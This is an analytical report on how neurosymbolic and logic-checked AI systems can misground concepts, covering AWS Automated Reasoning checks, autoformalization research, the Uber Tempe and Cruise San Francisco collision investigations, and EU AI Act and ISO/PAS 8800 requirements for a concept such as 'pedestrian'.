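The test used questions about 59 documents, with 377 correct answers and 186 that were wrong, incomplete or unsupported. The researchers made most of the bad answers by editing good ones, for example by removing a condition. They ran each case three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Recall is the share of correct answers that a method approved.

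| Method | Soundness | Recall | Accuracy | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 169 | 10 |
| ARc, two of three must agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 191 | 14 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 317 | 27 |
| three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 52.9% | 366 | 30 |
| one language-model judge | 97.9% | 35.4% | 54.6% | 400 | 35 |
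| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 976 | 118 |

A service that rejected every answer would score 100% for soundness. ARc came fairly close to doing that, since it failed to approve 85% of the correct answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. An and colleagues prefer soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. They also argue that a rejection is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. Both arguments are reasonable for a bank or an insurer, but "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is still a poor description of ARc, because it missed most of the correct responses.

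Repeated translation cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also eliminated nearly half the correct ones. It also seems to account for most of ARc's advantage over language-model judges. With a single translation, 7.8% of ARc's approvals were wrong, compared with 8.0% for a single judge that used no logic. Requiring three translations to agree lowered ARc's rate to 5.6%, while requiring three judges to agree lowered theirs only to 7.6%. This may be because a solver can compare whole formulas, while judges can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

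Nobody had corrected the policy models in that test. In a smaller study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But only 18 answers in the test deserved rejection, and the researchers had used some of the test cases while making corrections. A service that wrongly approved 15% of bad answers would have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18.

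The solver helped find some of the errors. One extracted rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding. For a question about denied boarding, the solver returned the verdict "Impossible" along with the two conflicting rules. Checking a long document this way would be a lot of work, since a 274-page one produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

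Feedback from the solver also helps chatbots revise their answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. But a language model had rewritten those answers to satisfy ARc. On the benchmark, ARc approved 23.6% of answers after ten rounds, and the panel of language-model judges rejected about four in ten of those. The judges also reject many correct answers, so their rejections don't show that ARc was wrong, but they are a reason to have people check revised answers separately.

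### Uses in regulated work

AWS markets the service to finance, healthcare and legal firms. AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) reports that Amazon Logistics cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes, and that the carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to under a minute. AWS has also described how the consultancy PwC applies the service to financial firms' duties under the EU AI Act. These reports cover time saved and new applications, but contain little information about how often the verdicts were right.

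*VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial agent that uses the same formalization method but puts the resulting rules into the language model's prompt as guidance. The agent may ignore them, and no solver checks its answer against them. The standard service does check answers, but according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it only returns findings, and the customer's software has to decide whether to block an answer.

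No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of ARc's accuracy. Outsiders also can't repeat An and colleagues' main test exactly, because the extended dataset isn't public.

### A leave policy that loses a year

AWS's help pages give an example of a correct proof from a wrong formula. A company gives parental leave to full-time employees with "1+ years" of service. The language model dropped the year of service and extracted the rule "if isFullTime is true, then eligibleForParentalLeave is true." The policy then approved leave for someone with eight months' tenure, a conclusion that follows from the extracted rule.

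AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests* repairs the rule by adding a variable, tenureMonths, that must be greater than 12. This still doesn't match the text, because someone with exactly 12 months has one year of service. The table shows the verdicts that follow from ARc's definitions when a chatbot tells a full-time employee "you qualify". In the last column, employees qualify if and only if they are full-time and have at least 12 months' tenure.

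| Employee's service | Correct answer | Extracted rule | AWS's repair | Two-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | doesn't qualify | Valid | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| exactly 12 months | qualifies | Valid | Satisfiable | Valid |
| 2 years | qualifies | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 2 years, translated as tenureMonths = 2 | qualifies | Valid | Satisfiable | Invalid |

AWS's page gives "Invalid" as the repaired policy's verdict for employees with less than a year's tenure. The repaired rule alone can't produce that verdict, because it gives a condition under which people qualify but doesn't exclude anyone else. The policy would need a second rule that excludes those employees. The last row of the table shows a translation error that AWS attributes to incomplete variable descriptions, which may not mention that users often give their tenure in years.

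Better descriptions don't help when the policy itself is unclear. Suppose an employee joined 14 months ago and spent six of those months on unpaid leave. The employee qualifies if a "year of service" runs from the joining date, which makes tenureMonths 14, but not if it counts only time worked, which makes tenureMonths 8. All three translations may use the joining date, and ARc then reports full confidence and a verdict of "Valid". The meaning of "employee" is just as uncertain if the company uses agency workers who work full-time hours.

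ARc also treats the user's statements as true. AWS warns that ARc might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Even a good translation bases the variables on what someone wrote, which may not match what happened.

### Symbol hallucinations

A wrong rule in ARc eventually leads to wrong verdicts that testers can notice. When developers train a network through a wrong rule, the network may instead learn wrong concepts that compensate for the rule. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) calls this symbol hallucination, in which the network reports concepts that don't seem to be in the input but lead to the correct answer.

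One example is a task about family relationships described in a short text. The rules could not derive the right answer from the facts in the text. Scallop, a neurosymbolic system trained on the task, added an invented fact, "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", and got the answer right. In another task, a decision tree identifies plants by the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. Scallop labelled the edge as finely serrated and the surface as smooth, and so named the right plant, although both features are hard to see in the photograph.

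Stein and colleagues looked at problems that Scallop solved but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong when prompted to supply the concepts for the same program. Scallop's concepts were correct in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for scenes of 3D objects and 16% for leaves. People judged the leaf concepts, and most disagreed with Scallop about edges and shapes. They barely agreed with each other about texture. These figures cover only cases where Gemini failed, so they don't show how often Scallop hallucinates overall.

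Symbol hallucinations include reasoning shortcuts, where the correct concepts would also have given the right label. A network can also hallucinate because the rules are wrong or incomplete, so that the correct concepts give the wrong label, as with the car whose vocabulary had no stop sign. In such cases, marking the concepts by hand makes the labels worse until someone repairs the rules.

### The case for pretrained concept extractors

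Stein and colleagues propose that developers prompt a foundation model, a large model pretrained on very broad data, to identify concepts instead of training concept extractors from scratch. An ordinary program then runs on the result. This could prevent many reasoning shortcuts, because a foundation model has already learned what "pedestrian" means from other data, so its use of the word no longer depends on the symmetries in the traffic rules.

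In their experiments, the trained systems were more accurate than the prompted ones on three of the five tasks: adding handwritten digits (by 11 percentage points), evaluating handwritten formulas (by 25) and identifying leaves (by 31). The prompted systems were more accurate on family relationships (by 39) and 3D scenes (by 15). Larger foundation models were more accurate and less affected by small changes to the images. Adding 3% random noise lowered accuracy on handwritten formulas by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one.

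The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably win on more of the tasks. Some of the trained systems' advantage also came from hallucinated concepts or memorized quirks of the data, so it isn't a good argument for training. Stein and colleagues accept that specialized fields with little pretraining data may still need fine-tuning, which can bring the old problems back. Medical findings may well be such a case, and the vision-language models that Debole and colleagues tested as annotators made many mistakes even on ordinary photographs. Stein and colleagues also leave open how to choose the concepts and write the program, which is what went wrong in the leave policy.

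### Testing a formula against its text

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents a way to test a translation without a correct answer to compare it with. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the step that changed the meaning and redoes it, up to three times.

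The evaluation used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. The last column shows the result when Claude looked for the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did everything else.

| Rules | Model | Equivalent before repair | After repair | After repair, Claude finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | – |
| traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
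| wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | – |
| wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

The first translations were probably better than the figures before repair suggest, because the later steps can also lose meaning. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the solver's verdict. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed the test were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong.

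Passing the test doesn't prove that a formula is right. The faulty leave rule would pass, because the model would translate it back as "full-time employees get parental leave" and then into the same formula again. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. For about 16% of the rules that had passed, it classed the back-translation as contradicting the original or unrelated to it. This figure is noisy, and it leaves out rules that only became stricter or looser, so it may not count an error like the missing year. The researchers warn against using these formalizations in safety-critical systems unless an independent expert has reviewed them.

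In *Safe Autoformalization*, a November 2026 paper from AWS, Acar and Goldweber set a more modest goal. They point out that a formula can be safe to enforce without matching the text exactly, as long as the text allows everything the formula allows. Their method collects several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from strict to loose. The search starts from a strict candidate that a language model accepts and moves to a looser one only if the language model confirms that the extra cases also satisfy the text.

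For the leave policy, the search might start at "full-time with more than 12 months". The next candidate, "full-time with at least 12 months", adds people with exactly one year, which the text allows. The third, "full-time", adds full-time employees with less than a year, so the search should stop before it. If the language model wrongly rejects a step, the rule is stricter than necessary but still safe, so only a wrong acceptance can make it unsafe.

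Experts judged the results on 20 statements about cloud security. Choosing the most common formula gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases, while the new method gave no unsafe results. When the researchers removed the ordering and asked the same language model about each whole formula, the result was unsafe in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate. However, the researchers confirmed that the new method made at least three unsafe choices on a further 152 statements. The proof of safety assumes that the language model never wrongly accepts a step, but it sometimes does.

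These results also matter for ARc's confidence score, which measures agreement between translations. Requiring agreement removes random errors, but several models can make the same mistake when a sentence is easy to misread.

### What stronger models leave unsolved

Recent models translate clear text very well. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which uses several language models and formally compares their outputs, reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of requirements. However, the researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving law, the main limitation was missing vocabulary. A stronger model can suggest a new variable, but it can't determine which of two reasonable meanings is correct if the company never chose one.

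A more capable language model can even hide a gap in the rules. In tests of legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) finds that language models were more accurate than a solver partly because they relied on assumptions missing from the text. The solver was more conservative and often found that a conclusion didn't follow. When language models wrote the formulas, they sometimes added permissions and obligations that the text didn't contain. As with Scallop's invented son, a correct answer can then rest on something that isn't in the input, and a good guess won't raise suspicion.

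For everyday concepts such as "full-time", pretrained models are still a better starting point than training on labels alone. Developers then need to measure how often the model applies each concept correctly and test cases where plausible readings differ. For the leave policy, these include employees with 8, 12 and 13 months of service, and the employee who took unpaid leave. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide the unpaid leave case before anyone can tell whether the formula is right.

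## Two road collisions in which the vehicle misclassified what it met

A moving vehicle can begin a programmed response within a fraction of a second of misclassifying something. Investigations describe this in two collisions, one involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in October 2023. Both vehicles combined learned perception with programmed responses. The Tempe findings come from a federal agency, and most of the San Francisco findings come from an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired.

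These collisions are relevant because the vehicles' programmed responses largely worked as designed but were based on wrong categories. Investigators did not describe either vehicle as neurosymbolic. They also did not examine how the companies had trained their networks, so neither collision is evidence of a reasoning shortcut.

### Changing categories in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 45 mph under computer control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car's software recorded.

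The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

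| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
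| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was crossing from the left, but until 1.2 seconds before the collision the software predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the road. Each time the software changed her category, it erased the evidence that she was moving across the road.

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car first classified her as a bicycle, could still have prevented the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away, and stopping would have required harder braking than the software allowed.

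The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared false alarms would cause needless emergency manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator was not alerted when it began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

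### Pedestrians outside crosswalks

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted her crossing even if it had. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It also says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. The final report treats the recognition failure and the missing goal as separate limitations, which seems clearer, because fixing one would not have fixed the other.

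Uber had good reason to expect people to cross between junctions. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered people doing this, and their training covered the hazard.

### The other causes in Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

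The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and too little protection against their growing complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked how operators behaved. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

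After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation with the crash data, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

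### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

In San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the consultancy Exponent to carry out a technical investigation and released a partly redacted version of it, attached to a law firm's internal review of how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024).

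The robotaxi classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Its tracking then became intermittent. The robotaxi started braking for an unidentified object ahead only 0.25 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

After an impact, the software chose a response based on what the vehicle had hit, where the impact was on the vehicle and how severe it seemed. It located the impact from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was low on the ground, and the lidar sensors that supplied the track could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the vehicle and classified a frontal impact as a side impact.

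The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it instead tried to pull over and stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map caused the software to treat the position as unacceptable. The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

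The software never recognised that the woman was under the vehicle. It stopped the vehicle because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a malfunction. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without the apparent wheel fault the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

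Exponent found that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person when choosing its response. The dragging happened because the software got the position and the type of collision wrong. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

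### The software recall

In November 2023, Cruise notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, that it was recalling the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the notice, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", and the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

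Cruise updated its collision detection software and reported that, with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was. The company had installed the update on its supervised test vehicles and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming operations.

The notice's description of the defect leaves out the mislabelled map. According to Exponent, a correct map would have shown that the robotaxi was already in an acceptable place to stop, so it would probably have stayed there despite misclassifying the impact. Koopman argues that software has to handle map errors anyway, because some are inevitable.

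### Catching an unstable category

In Tempe, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times between 4.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact. Training it on more images of people pushing bicycles, with the concepts labelled, might have made the classification more stable. Uber's later software recognised the woman from the same sensor data, so the data contained enough information to identify her. The NTSB did not report whether extra labels accounted for the improvement.

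Checking each moment separately against rules would have found nothing wrong, because a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object can all be on a road. Checking across time could have caught the problem, using a rule that a vehicle doesn't turn into a bicycle. Uber's repair is simpler and probably safer, because it keeps the record of the object's movement without having to decide what the object is.

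An uncertainty signal was the best chance of an early warning, and the repeated changes in classification would have been enough to trigger it. But the car would also have had to respond cautiously, such as by slowing down early. Uber had introduced the braking pause to avoid false alarms, so its engineers would have had to accept some needless slowing.

In San Francisco, the same kind of warning might have prevented the robotaxi's impact altogether. Koopman's timeline shows the track of the pedestrian dropping out 2.0 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. A rule to slow down when a nearby pedestrian vanishes from tracking would therefore have had about 1.2 seconds to take effect. (Exponent's summary says that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi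 had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline.)

### Finding a crossing that the rules left out

If Uber's software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her speed, but it would still not have had the missing goal. Confidence scores would not have revealed this gap, because a system can correctly classify someone as a pedestrian with high confidence and still have no rule for what that person may do next.

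A solver can check existing rules for contradictions, but it can't detect that a rule for crossing between junctions is missing. Comparing the rules with the operators' training material, which covered this hazard, would have exposed the omission without any new technology.

Until someone adds the missing rule, how the software treats unknown objects matters a great deal. Uber's software treated them as stationary, while Cruise's collision software treated them as people. Cruise's choice is safer when a vehicle has just hit something, but a car that stopped for every plastic bag on the road would be unusable.

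Exponent's published analysis doesn't show whether Cruise's software had a concept for a person trapped underneath the vehicle. The software may have had the concept but failed to recognize the situation in time, or it may have lacked the concept, in which case greater accuracy in its existing concepts would not have made up for the missing one.

### Catching a wrong category before the response

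Cruise's software classified the collision as a side impact and followed its rules by pulling over, so checking the response against the classification would have found no error. Comparing the classification with other evidence would have been more useful, because the robotaxi had braked for an object in front of it a quarter of a second before the impact, which made a frontal collision much more likely than a side one.

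Training on labelled collisions would have been difficult because there were so few. According to the law firm's report in Cruise's filing, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's vehicles in over five million miles. Simulated collisions with people lying on the road could have supplied more examples, but only if someone had thought of that situation.

An uncertainty signal could have worked if the response had also depended on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose the software had given a side impact a probability of 0.9 and a frontal impact 0.1, and that pulling over after a frontal impact is 100 times as harmful as blocking traffic after a side impact. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for staying put and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for pulling over. With this invented harm ratio, the robotaxi should pull over only if the probability of a frontal impact is below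 about 1%. Koopman's simpler proposal is that, after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, the robotaxi should have waited for a remote operator's permission before moving.

### Machine-readable traffic law

A 2026 proposal would check a vehicle's behaviour continuously against the traffic code. It comes from Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, the Samsung-owned maker of the reasoning engine RDFox. According to a trade-press article, *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), the companies say they have demonstrated software that turns written traffic law into machine-readable rules. They claim the software can give regulators and engineers deterministic evidence of why a vehicle made each decision.

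The proposal largely assumes that perception is accurate. Larkin writes that driver assistance systems already identify pedestrians, cyclists and hazards "with remarkable accuracy", and presents proof of legal compliance as the remaining obstacle. The reasoning engine may well apply the law correctly to the objects it receives, but it can't establish that those objects are on the road.

In Tempe, 2.5 seconds before impact, the engine would have been told that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane. It could have recorded a valid explanation of why the car had no duty to brake, even though the woman was crossing the road and not riding the bicycle. Even if she had been classified correctly, a right-of-way rule alone could have favoured the car, because her crossing broke Arizona law. The rules would also have needed to require drivers to avoid hitting people who cross illegally.

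A legal check might have been more useful in San Francisco. Before the Nissan hit her, the pedestrian walked across the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi recognised her correctly. It still sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian.

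Whether the engine would have flagged the acceleration depends on how someone translated that sentence into a formula. The formula could require the vehicle to slow down for every pedestrian in a crosswalk, or it could accept a reliable prediction that the pedestrian will be out of the way, in which case the robotaxi might have complied. As with the unpaid leave in the employment policy, a person with legal authority has to choose a reading before a solver can apply it.

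## Requirements for a concept in a safety-critical system

To prevent mistakes like those in Tempe and San Francisco, an engineer needs to know what requirements a concept such as "pedestrian" must meet. The EU AI Act, the main automotive standards and a US defence research programme all set requirements for how a system behaves and how its makers test it, but none appears to require that a concept inside the system represent what its name describes. Some of their general duties could be interpreted to include this requirement, and most of the other requirements for a concept come from research on shortcuts.

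### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Four articles matter most for concepts, in the current text that the European Commission publishes:

- *Article 9* requires developers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".
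- *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and instructions that state its accuracy and limits.
- *Article 14* requires that human overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and halt the system in a safe state.
- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and a declaration of the accuracy metrics in the instructions.

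None of these articles mentions the meaning of internal concepts. A developer could apparently meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting only how often the label is right. For DeepProbLog on the BDD-OIA driving data, the developer would publish the action score of 0.71 and omit the concept score of 0.39. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness.

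Article 9 of the EU AI Act offers the best basis for a requirement on concepts. It covers only known or reasonably foreseeable risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Researchers have documented reasoning shortcuts since at least 2023, so a developer who trains concepts from task labels alone would struggle to call these shortcuts unforeseeable. Annotating the concepts reduces the risk.

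Article 14 supports a second argument. If a car stops for a pedestrian but the screen gives a red light as the reason, the overseer can't interpret that output correctly, however well trained they are. A court might accept this reasoning, but the text of the article doesn't settle it.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A medical device that grades X-rays could fall into the second group. The Commission may relax individual duties for such products if their own safety laws give equal protection.

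The Act doesn't apply these four articles directly to cars. Under Article 109, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain vehicle rules for AI safety components. A requirement for concepts in cars would therefore have to come through vehicle law.

The 2026 regulation also assigns codes to the kinds of AI that an outside assessment body can apply to assess, including one for symbolic AI and another for machine learning on images. A body would presumably need both codes to assess a neurosymbolic product, but no code covers the link between the symbolic and learned parts, where grounding fails.

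### The automotive standards

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Uber's software posed this second kind of danger because it had no goal for pedestrians crossing between junctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers first have to decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and which need ISO/PAS 8800.

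ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on defining the input space, setting metrics and thresholds, checking datasets, collecting data from the field, and revalidating a system after retraining. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle includes checking how well the training and test data cover the situations the system will meet. None of the specification's clause headings refers to the meaning of internal concepts. ISO states that the document doesn't focus on the details of specific AI methods.

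*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should start from when they derive a requirement, including the vehicle's safety requirements, the definition of the input space, and weaknesses found in operation. Its worked example is a module that detects whether a car is inside its permitted operating area. "Inside the permitted area" is a concept much like "pedestrian", so developers should be able to derive a requirement for "pedestrian" in the same way.

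However, according to the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may need a person to take over. An engineer can therefore follow the document and still not know how many pedestrians the extractor is allowed to miss.

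ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, so its editors could still add a requirement on concepts.

### DARPA's neurosymbolic programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a three-phase programme on this kind of system. DARPA announced the selected teams in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). There were four teams, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*.

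DARPA's programme page *ANSR* defines a trustworthy system as one that is robust to disturbances, has a framework for assembling safety evidence, and is predictable with respect to some specification. A car that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light could meet all three conditions. It would stop reliably, its test results would look good, and its behaviour would match the stop rule exactly. The definition would exclude this car only if the specification covered its concepts as well as its decision to stop.

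DARPA hypothesises that adding symbolic knowledge will help systems generalise to new situations. The shortcut experiments suggest that this depends on grounding, since DeepProbLog's action score on synthetic roads fell from 0.80 to 0.62 on out-of-distribution images under changed rules. DARPA's page reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the funded systems generalise better.

### An audit that starts after perception

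In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for auditing neurosymbolic systems. They argue that many governance standards check whether a company has a risk process, not whether the system's decisions are right. The framework requires verification (proof that the system obeys a rule), traceability (a readable record of the reasoning) and correction (a way to fix errors without full retraining). They rate five families of systems on each requirement.

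Three of their ratings are for systems that Bortolotti and colleagues tested on synthetic driving scenes. The last column lists the concept scores from that test.

| System | Verification | Traceability | Correction | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck model | low | high | high | 0.61 |
| DeepProbLog | medium | high | medium | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | medium | medium | low | 0.46 |

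The concept bottleneck model has the lowest verification rating but the best concepts. It was trained with some concept labels and the other two models had none, so the models differ in more than design. The framework's ratings leave out whether people labeled the concepts, which is a problem because labeling matters a great deal for grounding.

Guo and colleagues recognise that perception is a weak point. They rate concept bottleneck models low on verification because nobody can prove that the network will recognise a red wing in all lighting. Failing to recognise the wing is an ordinary recognition error, though, and a shortcut is harder to find because the decision is still correct.

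The car that reads pedestrians as red lights would pass the framework's verification and traceability checks. Its decision to stop follows from the rule, and the log entry, "red light, therefore stop", accurately records the computation. Guo and colleagues claim that auditors can trace any error in such a system either to perception or to a rule, but here the car stops as it should, so no wrong decision prompts them to look. Guo and colleagues also see an advantage in how systems like DeepProbLog can adopt a new rule without full retraining. But a new rule that lets ambulances pass red lights would make an ambulance with the same fault drive at pedestrians.

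The framework checks the reasoning that follows grounding. An auditor could extend it with little extra work by comparing a sample of logged concepts with the images they came from.

Without that comparison, readable logs may do harm. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians' trust rose from about 67% to 94% when neurosymbolic explanations replaced purely neural ones, partly because the explanations used familiar medical terms. They attribute this finding to several studies but cite only one. A badly grounded system would use the same terms and could gain just as much trust.

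### A requirement set for "pedestrian"

The table lists what a developer would have to show before a car relies on the concept "pedestrian". The middle column gives each requirement's support in law, standards or research, and the last column gives the part inferred from the cases.

| Requirement | Support in a source | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. a written definition with boundary cases and operating conditions | ISO/PAS 8800: definition of the input space | applying it to a single concept, with boundary cases |
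| 2. evidence that training fixes the meaning | research on reasoning shortcuts only | making it a condition of use |
| 3. error limits weighted by harm | Article 9 and ISO/PAS 8800: metrics and thresholds | separate limits for each kind of concept error |
| 4. tests on new combinations and changed rules | research on reasoning shortcuts only | making it a condition of use |
| 5. doubt that triggers a defined fallback | Article 15: fail-safe plans as an option; Article 14: a safe halt | tying the fallback to doubt about a concept |
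| 6. retesting after every retraining | ISO/PAS 8800: revalidation after retraining | repeating the concept tests, not only the driving tests |
| 7. monitoring in use | Article 9 and ISO/PAS 8800: data from use | comparing concepts with what was on the road |

### Defining the concept and fixing its meaning

A workable definition of "pedestrian" might be "any person on or near the road who is not inside or riding a vehicle". Boundary cases then need decisions. A person pushing a bicycle counts, as do a wheelchair user, a person lying on the road, and someone in a carnival costume, but a figure on a poster doesn't. A child on a scooter is ambiguous, and the safest answer may be to count the child as both a pedestrian and a rider. The operating conditions might be city streets by day and night, rain but not snow, and distances up to 60 metres.

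The best available method is to have several annotators mark the same scenes independently and to revise the definition wherever they disagree. This can't show that the list of boundary cases is complete. Mistakes in the marks also limit how precisely anyone can measure the extractor's errors. If one mark in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect extractor will seem to make one error per 1,000 scenes. Reviewing every disagreement between the extractor and the marks would correct most of these mistakes, but not those where the extractor and the annotators missed the same person.

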